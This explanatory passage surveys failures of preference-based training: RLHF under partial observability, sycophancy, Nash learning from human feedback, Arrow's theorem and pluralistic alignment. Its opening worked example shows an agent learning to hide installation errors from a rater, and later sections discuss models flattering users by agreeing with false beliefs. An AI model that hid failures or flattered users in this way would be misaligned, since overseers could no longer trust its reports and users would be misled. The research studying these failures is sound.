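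*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical model of a rater who sees only part of what happened, guesses the rest, and compares runs by their expected value given that guess. Standard RLHF then optimizes how good a run looks to the rater. In one example, with invented numbers, an agent installs software and can send error messages to a place where the rater won't see them. An installation succeeds half the time, and a success is worth 6. A visible failure is worth −4, a hidden one −5 because it is harder to repair, and skipping the installation is worth 0. When the log shows nothing, the rater thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90 percent chance that it skipped the installation.

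| Agent's choice | True average value | Average value as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the installation | 0 | −0.5 |
| Install and show errors | 1 | 1 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 | 2.75 |

RLHF would therefore teach the agent to hide errors. Showing them would score higher only if the rater believed that an empty log meant a hidden failure more than 80 percent of the time.

An overly suspicious rater causes a different problem. If a successful installation normally leaves no message, and the rater assumes that silence means the agent did nothing, the agent learns to print long logs the rater doesn't want. Lang and colleagues call the first fault *deceptive inflation* and this one *overjustification*. They prove that when events fully determine what the rater sees, any suboptimal policy that RLHF selects over an optimal one must show at least one of the two faults relative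 to the optimal policy.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, so collecting more of the same feedback wouldn't help. In small simulations, modelling what the rater believed led to the best policy in three of four cases where standard RLHF had failed. This required exact knowledge of the rater's beliefs, which no developer has. ChatGPT's users are in a similar position to these raters when they click thumbs up on an answer based on web pages they haven't read.

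### Possible remedies

**Better instructions** have some support, mostly from experiments on automated judges. When Sharma and colleagues placed a request for truthful answers before each conversation that the Claude 2 reward model scored, best-of-n sampling gave less sycophantic responses. Instructions can also increase inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness, and the rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Policies trained on such rubrics agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent for policies trained on rubrics that stressed the opposite values. The researchers had searched for values likely to cause trouble, so randomly chosen ones would probably have less effect. Different instructions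 to human raters may help explain the gaps between the three preference datasets, but so may differences in the raters and topics.

**Expert raters** might notice more, as OpenAI's testers did. But expertise alone may not be enough, since Wen and colleagues' experienced readers misjudged 4 in 10 answers even before RLHF. Having more time may matter as much as expertise, because the correct answers in the reading task came from groups of people who worked without a time limit. Neither experiment compared experts with novices.

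**AI help for raters** has less direct evidence. Wen and colleagues note that most studies of such help don't test it on subtle, misleading errors. They tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own RLHF model. The reported bugs make this result uncertain too.

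Having people rate answers to other people's questions should reduce flattery if raters mainly reward answers that confirm their own beliefs. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but don't test it. The large gap for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena fits the idea, because its voters judge answers to their own questions. But Anthropic's raters also wrote their own messages, and the gap there was small. The change wouldn't eliminate flattery, since Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers sometimes preferred false replies even when the misconceptions were other people's. It also isn't possible with thumbs-up buttons, because users rate answers to their own questions.

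A developer can also correct the reward directly. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty on agreeing with false beliefs that keeps training from making such agreement more common:

$$\lambda = \max\Big\{0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\}$$

In the ratings-only row of the earlier example, the 0.2 penalty exactly cancels the users' preference. In one cited experiment, a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. The method needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

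**Testing for sycophancy before release** was the most obvious step missing from OpenAI's process. The company promised to add such tests and to block a release over bad behaviour even when user trials look good. The results can depend on which form of sycophancy is tested. Yang and colleagues found that the final version of Tülu 3 was 5.2 points less likely than the supervised fine-tuned version to abandon a correct answer under pressure, but 8.7 points more likely to agree with a user's opinions. The results also depend on the conversation's context. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 points across 14 models. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so a model tested only in blank conversations might pass and still flatter users it has information about.

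## Nash learning from human feedback and the problem of conflicting preferences

Better instructions and more careful raters don't help when raters want different things. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and 60 percent of raters rank them A, B, C from best to worst, while 40 percent rank them B, C, A. *Jackpot!* (2025) uses the same example with colours. A wins a majority vote against either of the others. But if raters compare every pair equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first, with scores of 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C.

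| Pair | Raters who prefer the first | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

The fit has to match how often each response wins overall. B wins 70 percent of its comparisons, A wins 60 percent and C wins 20 percent. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved more generally that, with unlimited data and equally frequent pairs, Bradley–Terry scores rank responses by average win rate, the voting rule known as the *Borda count*. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) adds that real reward models follow this rule only loosely, because they are trained on few comparisons and have to generalize across prompts.

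Both winners have a reasonable claim. A is the *Condorcet winner*, the option that beats every other in a majority vote. B is nobody's last choice, whereas 40 percent of raters like A least. If each rater's favourite is worth 1 and their least favourite 0, B is better on average whenever the majority values it at more than a third, but the rankings don't show how much the majority values B. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons, even with an unlimited number of them. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most users come from high-income families who don't want to read about grants for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention grants less, which slightly helps the majority but may seriously harm the rest.

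The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60 percent pretended to prefer C to B, B's win rate would fall to 40 percent and A would come first. The result also depends on how often raters compare each pair. If the dataset compared A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, A would come first even if everyone answered honestly.

Sometimes there is no majority winner. Suppose a third of raters rank A over B over C, a third rank B over C over A, and a third rank C over A over B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Unlike Tversky's participants, each rater is consistent, but the group's preferences form a cycle that no scores for A, B and C can reproduce.

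### A game between two policies

Nash learning from human feedback drops the single score. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the approach to a 2023 paper by Wang, Liu and Jin. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) developed the version that later work builds on. This version first trains a *preference model*, which takes a prompt and two responses and returns $\mathcal{P}(y \succ y' \mid x)$, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to $y'$. In the first example, the model would learn 60, 60 and 100 percent, in principle regardless of how often each pair appeared.

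The probability that one policy beats another is then an average over their responses:

$$\mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x),\; y' \sim \pi'(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\mathcal{P}(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

Training looks for the policy that does best against its most dangerous opponent:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} \mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi')$$

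This is a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Both players have the same options, so neither can guarantee a better than even chance of winning, and no policy beats $\pi^*$ more than half the time. The solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player gains by switching policy if the other does not.

In the 60/40 example, the equilibrium is to answer A every time, because A beats both alternatives. In the cycle, a policy that always answered A would lose to C two-thirds of the time, so the equilibrium gives each response a probability of one third, as in rock-paper-scissors.

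Munos and colleagues argue that this mixture reflects a divided population better than RLHF does, and is more stable. If the three groups make up 34, 33 and 33 percent, A leads slightly in the Borda count, and a policy that only maximizes reward would always choose A. The Nash policy changes only slightly, to 34, 32 and 34 percent. But this comparison leaves out the KL penalty. The fitted scores differ by less than 0.03, so RLHF with $\beta = 0.1$ and an even reference policy would also give a mixture, of about 38, 33 and 29 percent.

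The first example is a harder test of whether Nash learning serves a divided population, because the Nash solution there is the response that 40 percent of people like least.

### The Nash-MD update

Nash learning usually has a KL penalty as well, and each player pays for its own distance from the reference policy:

$$\mathcal{P}_\beta(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

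With the penalty, the game has exactly one equilibrium. Munos and colleagues approach it with an algorithm called Nash-MD, where MD stands for mirror descent. Each step has two parts. For a single prompt, with step size $\eta$, the algorithm first moves the current policy $\pi_t$ slightly back towards the reference policy, then raises the probability of responses that beat the result:

$$\bar\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \bar\pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta\, \mathcal{P}(y \succ \bar\pi_t)}$$

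The symbol $\propto$ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to one.

In the 60/40 example, suppose the policy starts by giving all three answers equal probability, with $\eta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Against this even mixture, A wins 57 percent of the time, B 63 percent and C 30 percent, so the first step gives them probabilities of 35, 38 and 27 percent. B leads because the opponent still often answers C, which B always beats. Once C makes up less than a fifth of the opponent's answers, A beats the mixture more often than B does and begins to catch up. Nash learning thus favours answers that beat a good opponent, rather than those that beat whichever answers are in the data, as the Borda count does.

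| Solution, starting from an even reference policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry scores, β = 0.1 | 5% | 95% | 0% |
| Nash learning, β = 1 | 36% | 37% | 27% |
| Nash learning, β = 0.1 | 64% | 31% | 5% |
| Nash learning, β = 0.01 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The same $\beta$ constrains Nash learning more strongly, because win probabilities only run from 0 to 1, while scores can differ by much more. With the strongest penalty, C stays common enough for B to keep a narrow lead.

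Munos and colleagues prove that, with suitably shrinking steps, the policy after $T$ steps is within $8/(\beta^2 (T+1))$ nats of the equilibrium. Many older methods guarantee convergence only for the average of all past policies, which would mean storing many copies of a language model. The bound is weak when the penalty $\beta$ is small: at $\beta = 0.008$, the value in their experiments, it is still 12.5 nats after 10,000 steps.

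### The summarization experiments

A language model has too many possible responses to list, so the practical version of the method uses samples. The policy generates $y$, an opponent generates $y'$, and a policy gradient uses $\mathcal{P}(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2}$ as the advantage, minus the KL term. The opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. The method is *self-play*, where the policy competes against itself, if the reference policy has no weight in the blend, but if it has full weight, the policy only learns to beat the reference policy it started from.

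Munos and colleagues trained T5X models on the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. Their preference model correctly predicted about 78 percent of raters' choices, compared with about 76 percent for a reward model of the same size. PaLM 2, a larger Google model, judged the trained policies.

| Weight of the reference policy in the opponent | Wins against RLHF | Wins against the supervised model |
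|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% | 98.3% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% | 98.2% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% | 98.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% | 98.7% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% | 98.5% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% | 98.2% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% | 96.5% |
| 1 (reference only) | 14.8% | 94.3% |

The policy trained only against the supervised model beat that model least often. It probably soon won nearly every comparison, according to the preference model, and so had little left to learn from.

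The 59.8 percent is the best result from eight settings, and the results at neighbouring settings drop to 51.9 percent and rise again, so it may partly be luck. Munos and colleagues say they did not aim to show that one method is better, since the two relied on different learned models. The experiment also had no human judges. The full results contain a cycle in which RLHF beats self-play, self-play beats a policy averaged over training, and the averaged policy beats RLHF. Each wins only 51 percent of comparisons, so this is poor evidence of real intransitivity.

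### Self-play and faster convergence

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) cites nine papers that train language models by solving such a game, several of them using self-play. The online version of IPO, the DPO variant with a fixed target gap, also approximates the equilibrium. Plain self-play can circle around the solution in a cyclic game, as each policy learns to beat the last.

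Later theory mostly concerns how to stop the circling. Raheja and Pochhi describe EGPO, whose latest policy converges because each update uses a one-step lookahead. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, prove that a related method converges to the equilibrium of the original game without a KL penalty, with the error eventually shrinking by a constant factor per step. Their proof requires an equilibrium that gives every response some probability, which the three-way cycle has but the 60/40 example doesn't. According to *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026), other methods either guarantee convergence only for the average policy or add a penalty for moving away from the latest one.

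Hosseini and colleagues avoid training. Their *Best-of-Nash* method draws $N$ responses, has a preference model compare every pair, solves the resulting game and picks a response at random with the probabilities given by the solution. On the Reddit summaries it matched the win rate of fine-tuned models. With 16 responses it needs 120 comparisons, while best-of-16 sampling needs only 16 scores. The quality of the result is also limited by that of the preference model. Their bound on how far the policy falls short of equilibrium grows with the model's error and with how poorly the samples cover the possible responses.

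### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that disagreement of this kind has no perfect solution. Take any rule that turns people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. It can't satisfy all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
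- No single person always decides the outcome.

RLHF visibly breaks the third condition, which is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, like Luce's axiom about individual choices. In the 60/40 example, A ranks first when the dataset contains only A and B. Adding comparisons with C puts B first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. This matters for developers because the "irrelevant" responses are whatever the model happened to write when they collected the data.

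The theorem doesn't apply to Nash learning, because Nash learning doesn't produce a ranking. Without a KL penalty, it matches a voting rule called *maximal lotteries*, which assigns probabilities to the options. The first condition may also be stronger than developers need. If raters disagree only about the best length for an answer, and each likes an answer less the further its length is from their ideal, majority preferences can't form a cycle and the median rater's favourite wins.

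*Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) proves that a Condorcet winner also has the highest Borda count if preferences meet one condition. Whenever most people prefer A to B and B to C, the majority for A over C must be at least as large as each of the other two. The 60/40 example doesn't meet this condition, because its majorities are 60, 100 and 60 percent, and the third is smaller than the second.

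### How far average welfare can fall short

Arrow's theorem uses only rankings and ignores how strongly people feel. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how much is lost by ignoring the strength of preferences. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and assume that the person prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma\big(s\,(u(y) - u(y'))\big)$, where $s$ measures how reliably people choose what is better for them. At $s = 5$, a person choosing between responses with utilities 1 and 0 picks the better one 99.3 percent of the time. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any allowed policy could reach to the average utility the method achieves.

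Suppose 11 percent of people value response X at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 89 percent value X at 0 and everything else at 0.05. X has about 2.5 times the average utility of the alternatives, but at $s = 5$ it wins only about half its comparisons, so it looks no better than they do. The majority's weak preference still lowers X's win rate, while the minority's strong preference can do no more than make its members choose X almost every time.

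When each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{s}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-s}}{1 - e^{-s}}$$

which is 2.5 at $s = 5$. Nash learning achieves this bound, with or without a limit on KL divergence. It therefore guarantees at least 39 percent of the best possible average utility in that case. RLHF and DPO have a distortion of at least about $s$ for large $s$, and at most the square of the formula, when the policy can move freely. With a limit on KL divergence, their distortion can grow exponentially with $s$, and if the dataset pairs responses in an unfavourable way, no function of $s$ bounds it.

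The exponential case arises when the data and the reference policy differ greatly. Suppose raters mostly compare X and Y with a third response, Z, but the reference policy almost never produces Z. The trained policy can then only choose between X and Y, whose scores depend mainly on how often they beat Z. A tiny minority that loves Y can make Y beat Z slightly more often than X does, so RLHF picks Y even though the majority prefers X. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the comparisons come from the reference policy.

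These are worst cases, and Nash learning doesn't always do better. In the 60/40 example, suppose each rater values their first, second and third choices at 1, 0.5 and 0. Without a penalty, Nash learning picks A, with an average utility of 0.6, while RLHF picks B, with 0.7.

### The worst-off group, several kinds of rater and personal models

Average utility can also be the wrong goal, since a policy may score well on it by neglecting a small group. In 2024, Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed training for whichever group does worst:

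$$\max_\pi \min_g \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_g(x, y)\big]$$

where $r_g$ is a reward model for group $g$. With the utilities above, the solution to the 60/40 example is to answer A a third of the time and B two-thirds of the time, which gives both groups 0.67. The answer would be the same if the second group were 1 percent of raters instead of 40. That protects minorities, but it also gives a tiny group with unusual demands as much influence as everyone else. The method also assumes that a developer can compare one group's scores with another's.

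A developer first has to find the groups, and comparisons alone may not reveal them. Suppose half of the raters in one population rank A over B over C and the other half rank them in reverse. In a second population, half rank B over A over C and half rank C over A over B. Everyone's second choice is B in the first population and A in the second, but every pair splits evenly in both, so anonymous single comparisons from the two look identical. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that developers need rankings of three or more responses to identify different types of rater. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) makes the related point that opposed groups can produce the same data as indifferent raters.

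Siththaranjan and colleagues try to detect disagreement without identifying individual annotators. Their reward model gives each response a distribution of possible scores. They trained it on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons without labeling which were which, then tested it on *jailbreaks*, prompts written to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1 percent of the prompts. Judging answers by the bottom 1 percent of their score distribution cut this to 13.4 percent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2 to 66.2 percent.

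Personalization would give everyone in the 60/40 example their first choice. It does not solve the problem when the answer affects other people, as with instructions for a weapon, and a model that learns what each user likes may also learn to flatter them. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) combines shared and personal training, and tests what happens when some groups are three times as large as others, an imbalance that biases the shared part towards the majority.

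Few datasets allow such work. *MixDPO* (2026) notes that about 115 raters produced Anthropic's data, which doesn't record who made each choice. *PEARL* (2026) finds that PRISM, with 1,500 participants, is the only public dataset in which identifiable people with known preferences rate several models' responses to the same prompt. Community Alignment has 3,603 raters, and *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that they were told to follow their own opinions instead of a standard rubric, which makes disagreement easier to see.

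### Whether the problem is large enough to matter

Nash learning takes more computation than RLHF because it needs two responses for each update, and the blended opponent requires running both the current and the reference policy for every token. Zeng and colleagues add that the game is harder to optimize than an ordinary reward and needs cautious updates. None of the leading systems' training recipes described earlier includes Nash learning, although companies don't publish everything they do. The preference model is also a learned proxy, so the policy can exploit its errors, as it can exploit a reward model's.

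The case for accepting these drawbacks would be stronger if human preferences often formed cycles, but there is little evidence that they do. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows, but the proof assumes that people rank responses at random. Real raters agree on many comparisons, such as preferring a correct answer to gibberish. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tested its method on cycles that the researchers built by switching criteria between pairs, for instance from honesty to helpfulness. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) found cycles in 51 of 57 subjects of a benchmark, but the "voters" were measures such as accuracy and running time.

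Votes on Chatbot Arena are the closest thing to a large test on people. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 beat every other model in the sample, making it a Condorcet winner, but the votes didn't fit a strict overall order. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that one score per model fails for similar models. The study doesn't distinguish between voters differing from one another and each voter treating similar answers in a special way. Both studies compare models by averaging over many prompts, which can hide disagreement about individual answers.

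*Whose Gold?* (2026) found that two experts who judged the same item disagreed 50.1 percent of the time. The study's two pools of raters also differed substantially on individual items, yet they ranked the models identically. Reward models train on judgments of individual items, so this disagreement can affect them even when the rankings are stable.

Such disagreement can matter even without cycles, as in the 60/40 example. It is less clear how much of it comes from distinct groups of raters and how much from noise, and the two call for different remedies. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' rankings of AI-generated graphics, proposes a test. If raters share one order and make random mistakes, majority cycles should be rarer than with random rankings, whereas factions with unrelated tastes should make cycles more common. The test requires several people to rank the same outputs, but most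 preference datasets have only one label per pair.
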